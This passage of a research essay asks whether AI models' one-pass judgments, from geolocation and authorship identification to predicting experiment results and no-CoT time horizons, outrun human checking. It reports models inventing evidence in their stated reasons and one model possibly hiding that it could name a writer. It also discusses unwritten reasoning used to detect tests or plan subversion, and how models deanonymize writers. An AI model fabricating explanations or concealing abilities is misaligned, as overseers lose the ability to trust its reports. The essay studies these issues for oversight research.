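| Breast tissue (in mammograms) | Predict race from breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Denser bones | Dim the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| One telltale area, such as a marker in a corner | Black out any one ninth of the X-ray | 0.90–0.91 |

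The first three explanations fail because the suspected trait predicts little by itself, and the last two because the network still does well when the suspected source is removed. The network scored high even on images filtered to leave only very fine detail, which the radiologists in the team could not recognise as X-rays. Heavy blurring lowered AUCs to between 0.64 and 0.72. Banerjee and colleagues accept that a combination of many weak features could still explain the result, but they could not isolate any.

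They also write that human experts can't do this task. That is plausible, but none of the experiments they list measured how well radiologists do, so the case for the second grade is weaker here than for the retina. They also didn't try to teach anyone the skill, so the third grade is untested.

The finding matters for oversight because a network can pick up race while learning something else. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its internal numbers. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The network had therefore encoded information about race, though this doesn't show that it used that information in diagnosis. If it did, and made worse diagnoses for Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell, but a hospital with records of race and patient outcomes could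 find the problem by comparing error rates between groups. People may therefore be able to check many such judgments together even when they cannot check them individually.

### A place from a street scene

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a scene from Google Street View and mark on a map where they think it is. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, built a system that plays this game and gives no reasons at all. It works as follows:

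1. An image network processes four views of the scene, one in each direction, and turns each into a list of numbers. The program averages the four lists.
2. One further layer gives a probability for each of the areas, or cells, into which the researchers had divided the world.
3. For the five most probable cells, the program compares the averaged list with stored lists from places in the training data and looks for the closest match.

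In training, the network got partial credit for cells near the right one. Each cell's weight was

exp(−(d − d₀) / 75)

where d is the distance in kilometres from the true location to the centre of that cell, and d₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km further away has a weight of 0.37, and one 750 km further away has almost none. The network therefore learned which cells are neighbours.

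On 5,000 new locations, PIGEON named the right country 92% of the time. Half of its guesses were within about 44 km of the true location, and 40.4% were within 25 km. Nearly all of this accuracy comes from the single pass, with little contribution from the stored places. Removing step 3 from a slightly simpler version of the system raised the median error only from 45 to 50 km.

Haas and colleagues entered PIGEON in 458 matches against people who did not know they were playing a program. It did better than players in the game's Champion Division, the top 0.01%, and then won all six games against one of the world's best professionals. At this one task, a system with no written working and no search was better than the best people it played. No system has done that in Go with a single pass.

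Some of that skill may come from recognizing how the images were made rather than from knowing geography. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the competitive player Sam Patterson on these clues. Street View images come in several generations of quality, and some countries have only one. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joins the pictures left large rifts in the sky. People learn these clues too, but a network can easily pick up others that nobody has noticed. Haas and colleagues also trained a related model on ordinary photographs, with none from Street View. Its median error on a collection of Street View scenes was 415 km. That model was given one image per place instead of four and was tested on different scenes, so the camera explains at most part of the difference between the two models' errors.

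The matches support the first grade of irreproducibility, in which people cannot do as well as the system at the same speed. Haas and colleagues did not test what a professional could do with a week and a library of reference pictures, so we don't know whether the second grade applies.

### o3's guesses

PIGEON cannot explain its guesses, but a language model can write reasons alongside its own. In spring 2025, people began to test o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, which works in written steps and can search the web. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a photograph of a beach, and it correctly identified Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The blogger Scott Alexander then tried harder pictures in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, published on Astral Codex Ten. All except a picture of a plain were private photographs that had never been online. Alexander removed the hidden data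 from the files and flipped the pictures left to right.

| Photograph | Taken in | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Near the border of Texas and New Mexico | The right region, about 180 km off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Near Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| Student's room | California | Ohio |
| Close-up of a lawn | Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
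| Close-up of a brown river | The Mekong, Thailand | The Ganges, India |
| Suburban house | Michigan | Minnesota |

One of Alexander's readers tried ten more photographs, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* lists the results. Four guesses were within about 3 km and three were thousands of kilometres off, including one that placed central Illinois in Japan. The model did best at tourist spots, as one would expect if its skill depends on how many pictures of a place were in its training data.

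Patterson, who ranks just below the Champion Division, played five rounds against o3 and narrowly lost. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that Patterson made the better guess in three rounds, but o3 was much closer in the two it won. HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge* gives the score as 23,179 to 22,054. Patterson says in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that people still decide much faster.

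On this evidence, o3's guesses do not reach even the first grade, because a strong player came close to matching them in less time. Its guesses about the beach and the rocks look more impressive, and Alexander doubted that any person could place those pictures, but nobody ran a proper contest on them. The best human players also make guesses they can't explain. Trevor Rainbolt, the game's best-known player, said he could "never explain" one of his.

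### Do the written clues account for the guess?

For the beach, o3 mentioned tan sand, medium surf, a few low dunes, an American-looking kite and a grey winter sky. A person can understand these clues and check most of them against the picture, but they would fit a great many beaches in California, and it is hard to see how they single out this one. Alexander thought the explanation poor, yet was somewhat reassured that the model seemed to use cues people can understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky. Understanding the cues isn't enough to reproduce the guess, though, because a person would also need to know things like the colour of the sand at a thousand other beaches.

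Some of the clues that models give are false. *GeoRC* (2026) compares models' reasons with those of expert GeoGuessr players. Models that rival the experts at finding the place are worse at explaining their answers. Even the best models invent evidence, such as road signs in a particular language that don't appear in the picture, and some claim to have used Google Maps when they had no tools. The experts often rely on very small details, while the models mostly mention things that fill a large part of the image. *GeoRC* suggests that the models may lose small details when they process the picture. If so, their accuracy must come from something else in the image, which may or may not be the large objects they mention.

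*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a system whose reasons cover 63% of the experts' clues, a record at the time. This score measures agreement with people, so a model would lose points if it found the place by a cue unknown to people and reported that cue honestly. A model could also gain points by listing things typical of the country after it had settled on an answer.

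A better test is to change the picture, because removing a stated clue should affect the guess if that clue produced it. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) masked clues in photographs given to o3 and found that hiding one was often not enough to stop the model from locating the photograph, since it could still use the others. *GeoCloak* (2026) describes a photograph that a model correctly placed in Columbus, Ohio. After the researchers removed the main clue, the model gave the same answer and based its explanation on other details. When they added a plaque honoring the Cuban writer José Martí, the model guessed Coral Gables, Florida, and changed its explanation to match.

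The plaque shows that a clue people can read may actually determine the answer. The unchanged guess is harder to interpret. The scene may have contained several good clues, any of which was enough, as it would be for a human player. Or the model may have recognised the place from the whole image and then written down whatever supported the answer. To tell which, researchers would have to remove all the clues the model mentions together, do the same with any new clues in each later explanation, and check whether the guess changes.

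*Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) studied a related case, a network that chooses between three countries and produces no text. The parts of the image that mattered most to the network, including vehicles, road markings and barriers, held more of the information than random parts of similar size. So at least some of what such a network uses is visible to people. The study leaves a comparison with human reasoning to future work.

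The evidence conflicts on whether a model needs written steps to work out where a photograph was taken. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) found that a step-by-step method modelled on human play improved accuracy by up to 25%. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that using a fixed amount of reasoning for every picture leads to more invented evidence and worse guesses. On one public benchmark that Astral Codex Ten cites, models without special training in reasoning did almost as well as those with it. This suggests that most of the skill is in recognising the scene, although the models without that training may still write a few lines before they answer, so the benchmark does not cleanly measure a single pass.

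None of these studies included the most direct test, giving strong players the model's clues without the picture and asking them to guess the location. If the players guessed as accurately as the model, the clues would account for its accuracy. If they missed by hundreds of kilometres, part of the judgment would be missing from the text. But the clues might simply be imprecise, since "tan sand" leaves out the exact shade in the picture, so a second group of players would need both the clues and the picture. If they were still less accurate than the model with as much time as they wanted, that would be evidence for the second grade.

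## Text: the next word, the author and the result of an experiment

Every token in a chain of thought is a single-step judgment. Most of a language model's training consists of such judgments, because a new model learns by predicting the next token of text that people have written. Researchers can give people the same task and compare their scores with the model's.

### People against models at guessing the next token

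Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues made this comparison in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), a few months before Roger published the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses. They built a website where players went through a random passage of web text one token at a time, guessing each token and then seeing the right answer.

Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. On the same text, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56% right. GPT-Neo-125M, a network about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, did better than any of the sixty people.

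People may score poorly at guessing tokens because nobody practises it. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. So people don't improve quickly, but a chess master needs a decade of practice, and the experiment didn't test the effect of practising for years.

Tokens are also an awkward unit for people, since many are fragments of words and the players had not studied how the models split text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell how much of this came from the players' trouble with fragments, because counting only whole words also removed many rare names, which a model is more likely than a person to predict correctly.

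*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may win at this game because they store more general knowledge than people. That may well be right, but the challenge to oversight depends on that same knowledge. The paper also points out that a system can predict tokens well and still plan badly, which fits Roger's second hypothesis.

### Perplexity

Counting correct guesses ignores how confident the predictor was. Researchers therefore usually score a language model by its perplexity, which depends on the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

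perplexity = 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂ p

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The values of −log₂ p are 1 and 3, so L is 2 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Perplexity rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to a token that does occur. If the model had given the second token 1/128, the perplexity would be 16.

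A person cannot write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues got round this by showing people a passage and two candidates, the real next token and one that a small language model had generated. The 54 participants said how likely one was compared with the other. If a person thinks that each token x is r(x) times as likely as the real one, then that person's probability for the real token is

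1 / Σ r(x)

The sum includes the real token, for which r is 1. If only two other tokens are plausible, the first half as likely as the real token and the second a quarter as likely, the real token's probability is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. Asking about every token would take 50,000 questions per passage, so the researchers asked about a few likely ones and weighted the answers to make up for the tokens they left out.

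People did worse than GPT-2 small, a network with 117 million weights, on this measure too. But this result is weaker evidence than the count of right guesses, because participants had only 11 levels of confidence to choose from, some found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs get worse perplexity scores.

Neither score means every token in a chain of thought is beyond human ability. GPT-2 predicted text better than people do but wrote much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to allow for every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one that makes sense. Most tokens in "approach B looks more promising" are ordinary grammar. The important one is "B", and whether it is a good choice depends on what the model has learned about research.

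### Thousands of lifetimes of reading

Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 770 million words in 70 years, which is roughly a billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or 300 such lifetimes of reading. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, or 15,000 lifetimes.

People learn far more from each word than models do, and can write a coherent paragraph without 300 lifetimes of reading. The volume of text matters most for rare patterns. A turn of phrase that occurs once in ten million words would appear about 77 times in the reader's life, and more than a million times in Llama 3's training. If it is slightly more common in one kind of text than in another, the reader has almost no chance of noticing, but a model can learn the difference.

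### A man's blog post or a woman's

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "strongly superhuman" at guessing a writer's gender from a writing sample. The task was to pick the man's post from a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The bloggers had stated their own gender.

Five people judged 100 pairs and got 60% right. A Llama 3 model trained on correct answers got about 80% right. The model only had to produce a label, with no written reasoning, so each answer was a single-step judgment.

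"Strongly superhuman" is a generous description of this result. With 100 pairs, the human score has a margin of error of about ten points, and the five people had no training. A short lesson on how men's and women's blogs differ might help, as a short lesson helped people tell men's retinas from women's.

Wen and colleagues were mainly interested in how to train a model that is already better than its teachers. The usual method is to train the model on examples labelled by people. When the five people labelled examples for this purpose, only 53.8% of their labels were right. With nearly as many wrong labels as right ones, a model can learn almost nothing from them about which of its own patterns to use. Prompting the model with these labels produced much worse results than prompting it with correct answers.

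### Training without anyone's labels

The alternative that Wen and colleagues developed, called Internal Coherence Maximization, has the model label the examples itself. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, according to this score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

For the first part, the model estimates the probability of each label given all the other labeled examples. If the labels follow a pattern that the model knows, each one is easy to predict from the rest. The log probabilities of four labels predicted at 90% add up to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42, compared with −2.77 for four predicted at 50%. The constant α, which starts at 50, sets how much this part counts.

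A set of identical labels would also be easy to predict, so contradictions lower the score. Two labels contradict each other if one marks post A as more likely than post B to be the man's and the other marks the reverse.

The search works like this:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
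3. If this creates a contradiction, change the conflicting labels to whichever consistent combination scores highest.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, occasionally keep the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on. This helps the search to escape from early mistakes.
5. Repeat, sometimes going back to examples that already have labels.

The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had found, without giving it any information about how men and women write. The trained model got 79.7% of the blog posts right, compared with 80.5% for a model trained on the true answers.

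The method fails if the model does not already connect the task with the right idea. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance because it could not have known about this preference.

They had the answers for both the blog posts and the poems, so they could see that the method worked on the posts and failed on the poems. On a question that nobody can answer, a neat and consistent set of labels could follow the truth or some other pattern more prominent in the model. The method also produces only labels, so its users do not learn which features of a blog post give the writer away.

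### Naming the writer

An anonymous text has far more possible authors than the two possible answers in this gender test. In April 2026, Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had tested o3 with a photograph of a beach, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on unpublished writing. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that the model named her from 125 words of a draft column about a television series. It also named her from a progress report on a pupil's work and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

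The reasons Opus 4.7 gave were often "absolute nonsense", in Piper's words. After reading her review of an old film, for example, it said that effective altruists, whose movement she has links with, famously love that film. Piper thinks the models pick up tiny habits of style and then explain their guesses as if they were detectives. Opus 4.7 could not identify friends of hers who had published little, but when given one friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other members of the chat. This may be because friends share habits of style without noticing.

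Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence, because the book could have been in the model's training data.

A much larger test avoids this problem. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had been public. One researcher, who had helped to run the conference, carried out this part of the study alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Each model received one review, with no list of names and no web access. The researchers also tested recently published writing. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, did best.

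| Text | Share for which Fable 5.2 named the right person |
|---|---|
| Unpublished ICML 2020 reviews | 55% |
| Published reviews from the *Nature* family of journals | 78% |
| Recent papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 46% |
| Recent Reddit comments | 31% |
| Recent Reddit comments by very active users | 69% |

These scores depend heavily on how much of a person's writing a model has seen. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only authors' names and asked how well it knew each one. It then identified 92% of the stories by authors it had said it knew well, and under 2% of texts by people it had said it did not know at all.

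Fable 5.2 could reason in writing before it answered, so its scores do not measure a single pass. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its score only from 88% to 89% for Reddit users it called very familiar, but from 8% to 38% for users it called a little familiar. This suggests that the model does most of the work of identifying familiar writers in very few steps. However, the prompt asked for a list of observations at every setting, so the model always did some writing.

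Comparisons with people are scarce. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave 20 researchers the titles and abstracts of five papers each, with five possible authors for every paper. The researchers ranked the right author first 11% of the time, and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B did so 42% of the time. Picking at random would give 20%, so either something about the task misled the researchers or they were very unlucky. Their score is therefore a poor guide to what people can do, though the model clearly beat chance.

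Gloire and Mitra also had one model revise another's answers over several rounds. The best single model kept the right author on its shortlist in 61% of cases at the first attempt. After the rounds of revision, the figure was 54%, even though the shortlists were longer. An abstract contains limited evidence about its author, and more discussion does not add any.

### Style and plain facts

Ordinary facts, such as a job, a town and an unusual hobby, are enough to identify who wrote some anonymous texts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that summarises what a person has revealed and searches the web for a match. It identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers removed users' links to their real identities before the test, but they had chosen only users who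 posted such links, and these people were probably easier to find than most.

Lermen and colleagues write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. They think the models mainly make the work faster, doing in minutes what could take a person hours. In a related experiment that matched forum accounts to professional profiles, having a model reason in writing about the most likely candidates raised the share of people found at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. Identifying people this way is only the first grade of irreproducibility, and people can check every fact along the way.

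Recognising a style is harder to check, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that affected its answer. Desai and colleagues tested one such reason in a related task, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. The researchers took 190 documents with dates in them and changed every year to 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts on who had written the text changed, no more than when they reran the original prompt, so the dates had almost no effect on its answers even though its explanations cited them. For a weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same change altered 30 verdicts about who had come up with the ideas.

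A model may also be able to do more than its answers show. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Piper's kind of test, is by a little-known writer whom Opus 4.7 had been able to name. The next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never named the writer correctly. Commenters disagreed about whether the model had lost the skill or had learned not to show it. One had seen Claude come close to the right person in its reasoning, then answer that it had no idea.

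### Which finding is the real one?

Predicting how an experiment will turn out is closer to the judgment that "approach B looks more promising" than identifying a writer is, because a writer's identity is a fact about the past. An unusually clean test of such predictions comes from neuroscience.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called BrainBench, built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different finding, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "increases" to "decreases". Test-takers pick which version is the original, so guessing scores 50%.

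A program ran each version through the model, calculated its perplexity and chose the version with the lower perplexity, which is the one whose tokens the model rated more probable on average. An illustration in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a later study with the same test, gives perplexities of 1.459 for one version and 2.173 for the other, so the program would choose the first. The models wrote nothing. Because the whole text already exists, a transformer can calculate the probabilities of all its tokens in one pass, so the judgment takes one pass per version and a comparison of two numbers.

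The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the 171 human experts 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of experts who rated their knowledge of the topic highest. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than the original text predictors.

Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had simply memorised the abstracts:

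- They compared how far an ordinary compression program could shrink each text with how predictable the model found it. A text that compresses badly but hardly surprises the model has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not.
- They looked at publication dates. Abstracts from early 2023, which were likelier to have appeared online as drafts before the models' training, were no easier than later ones.
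- They trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out all drafts and all the test abstracts. It still beat the experts.

When the models were given only the sentences that differed between the two versions of the abstract, their scores dropped sharply, so they must also have been using the background and methods.

A good reader may also find hints of the result in an abstract, because scientists write abstracts after they know the result and choose background that leads up to it. The experts saw the same hints, so the comparison is fair, but a model given only the plan of an experiment might score well below 81%.

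Luo and colleagues suspect that predictions in neuroscience depend on combining many noisy signals from thousands of papers. If so, they argue, reasoning step by step would not help, though it should help if prediction works more like deduction. They left this for others to test. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on text running backwards also do very well on BrainBench, so these models do not succeed by following an argument from beginning to end.

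The experts answered in an online study and did not have a month to research their answers, so BrainBench establishes only the first grade of irreproducibility. It also suggests two ways of checking a model from outside. The first is to use the model's confidence. The larger the gap between the two perplexities, the more often the model was right, so an overseer could learn from past cases how far to trust a judgment. However, confidence is a better guide to accuracy in some models than in others. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence and gave the worst answers.

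The other way to check a model's answer is to ask someone else. The difficulty of questions correlated at only 0.15 between people and models, but at 0.75 between one model and another. A human expert who is worse on average may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would repeat.

### Choosing the next experiment

An AI research assistant has to make this kind of prediction all the time. It has more ideas than it can test, so it must guess which will work.

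*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) studies the problem in its simplest form, where a model reads a research goal and two ideas and predicts which idea will score better on a set of standard tests. Its hypothesis is that language models can do this better than human experts because they can learn from far more papers and notice subtler patterns. But o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that looked up relevant papers. o3 reasons in writing before it answers, so a lack of written steps cannot explain its failure.

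Training on known outcomes seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used public rankings of published methods to determine which idea in a pair had worked better, and trained fairly small models on these pairs. The trained models matched or beat the frontier models of the time. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, that skilled intuition needs practice with good feedback. The results cover only language processing, and the study does not measure whether the trained models would help people choose better projects.

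*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer to an assistant's real work. It uses more than 2,600 records of nine kinds of AI experiment, and asks models to rank possible changes by how well they will work. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments of the same kind raised the correlation between its ranking and the true one by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These lessons also made the best improvement found over several rounds of choosing and testing, with a fixed budget, 15.8% larger. Lessons from other kinds of experiment made it 11.6% larger.

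The study compared 13 models and varied how much they reasoned, so it does not isolate a single pass. But for this task, adding knowledge from past experiments could improve the rankings more than switching models or adding reasoning did.

Of the judgments about text, predicting the result of an experiment matters most for oversight, because it affects which experiments people run and so which evidence they see. If a model names the wrong author, somebody who knows the right one can correct it, but if an assistant rejects a good idea, nobody runs the experiment that would reveal the mistake. The assistant's record might even look excellent if it always picks safe ideas that bring small improvements.

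A laboratory can correct for this by running some of the rejected experiments, chosen at random. The experiments behind *Language Models as AI Research World Models* took an average of about 66 hours on one high-end AI chip, so a well-funded laboratory could afford to repeat the test many times, but it could not do so for a choice between two three-year programmes.

Luo and colleagues worry about a similar effect on human scientists, who may drop a study because a model predicts that it will fail. Dropping it will often be sensible, but the model learned from the existing literature, and where that literature is wrong, the dropped study might have led to a breakthrough.

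## GPT-6 Astra answering without written reasoning

A language model that names an author or picks an experiment in one pass may be relying mostly on memory. Roger's hope rested instead on a limit to how much a model can work out in one pass, and his figures date from 2023. Researchers have since tested that limit in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, by making it answer hard questions without writing out any reasoning.

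### The depth of one pass

To show how to count opaque serial depth, the longest run of operations that bypasses readable text, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two operations in a row.
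- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them in two rounds and applies the function, which takes four.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in two rounds, which takes three.

The depth is therefore nine, although the network performs 47 operations in total.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use slightly different rules, under which one operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer, they get roughly

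depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers the network keeps for each token), S is the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Almost all of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. With a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, one layer's depth breaks down like this:

| Operation in one layer | Depth |
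|---|---|
| Three sums over 8,192 numbers | 3 × 13 = 39 |
| One sum over an inner layer four times as wide | 15 |
| One sum over 128 numbers, to compare two tokens | 7 |
| One sum over 131,072 tokens | 17 |
| Everything else | 8 |
| Total | 86 |

A network with 100 such layers has a depth of about 8,600. Doubling the hidden size adds only 400, and doubling the length of the text adds 100.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. Based on past trends, they expect depth to double only every three or four years. Depth would grow much faster if developers stopped having models reason in text. A model that fed its internal state back into its first layer 1,000 times, instead of writing tokens, would have 1,000 times the depth, or 8.6 million in the example.

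These totals are comparable only when they are calculated using the same rules. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research calculates a depth of at most 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same network. Some depth has little to do with reasoning. About 12,200 operations in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers, a procedure with no learned weights.

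### How long would a person need?

Depth limits what a network can work out in one pass, but it doesn't tell us how much a given network actually does with its layers. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarise a more direct measurement from their June 2026 paper *Think Fast*. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.)

They and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The researchers also estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need for each question. They used measured times for the question sets that included them, ran small trials for others, and had the language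 model Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest.

They then fitted a curve to each model's results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the model's success rate after a correction for lucky guesses, and k sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, it has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. With written reasoning, the horizon for software tasks has doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to models writing more reasoning rather than doing more of it in one pass.

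They also suggested that a model might use three minutes' worth of unwritten thought to decide whether to follow an instruction, judge whether a situation looks like a test, or choose between several visible options. "Approach B looks more promising" is an example of the last. They doubted that three minutes would be enough for complex, long-term plans to gain power. If the trend continued, models would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, which they thought would make much more subversion possible.

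### Ten sets of questions that do not exist

Astra seems to have reached that point in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from the same project, estimates Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The researchers ran Astra on 37 of the question sets. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, and Astra was instructed to give the answer first and stop. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37. This is a problem because finding the point where success falls to one half requires questions long enough for the model to fail, and the suite had too few. The 31 single-token sets alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data at random to test how much the estimate varied, the median was 7.2 hours and the range had no upper limit.

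They therefore invented ten more sets, with questions that would take a person between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every one wrong. This brought the estimate down to 18.7 minutes. The result depends a good deal on what they invented:

| Invented sets, all scored at 0% | Middle estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
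| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

One reader objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict scores of zero on such questions, so the assumption needs other evidence. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to questions the model nearly always gets right is uninformative too, and that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. That is reasonable, but the curve fits their assumption badly. With a horizon of 18.7 minutes and the published slope (k = 0.554), it predicts 26% success on two-hour questions, where they assumed a score of zero.

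A more cautious method leaves out the question sets that Astra has nearly mastered and gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes. This is probably too low, since it discards Astra's best results. The interval for GPT-5.5 was also wide, from under a minute to about an hour, so the two horizons alone cannot prove that Astra is better. The scores on individual tasks are much stronger evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

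If the estimate is roughly right, the model seems to reach many of the same answers as people in fewer sequential steps, with more of the work done in parallel or stored in advance. At Roger's rate of a millisecond per neuron, 15 minutes of thought allows 900,000 firings in a row. Even a pass as deep as 17,000 operations has only about a fiftieth as many steps, and one firing does more than one elementary operation. People don't use those minutes efficiently, though, since they reread the question, lose track of their reasoning and write things down.

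### Knowledge and calculation

The scores on individual tasks show where that works:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Human time at which Astra is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% | No reliable value |
| British school-leaving exams, text answers | 69% | 78% | No reliable value |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% | No reliable value |
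| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

GPQA Diamond contains multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard even for people with advanced degrees. GPQA reported in 2023 that people who had a doctorate in the right subject, or were working towards one, got 65% of the full set right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Diamond's questions were chosen from the full set largely because experts got them right and most other people didn't, so the 65% can't be compared directly with Astra's 89%. Still, Astra gives specialist-level answers in three sciences in one pass, and few people could answer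 at that level in all three, however long they had.

But each GPQA question has an answer that a human expert wrote and other experts could confirm. The test can show that a model knows more subjects than any one person, but not that it can make judgments beyond the ability of all people. The questions also require both knowledge and calculation, so the rise from 64% to 89% doesn't necessarily mean that Astra knows much more science than GPT-5.5.

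Sudoku and KenKen, a similar number puzzle that adds arithmetic, need little knowledge beyond the rules. They are hard because each digit restricts the others, so the solver has to make a long series of deductions or try possibilities and abandon those that fail. Astra is still bad at both, and its sudoku score is only six points higher than GPT-5.5's.

Astra has improved at more than recall, and some of its largest gains are on tasks that need steps in order. In the lookup task, the model must find each item to know where to look for the next, and Astra follows chains of up to ten links without a mistake. Its score also rose from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning, and from 59% to 99% on a test named after Sally–Anne, a classic psychology task about false beliefs.

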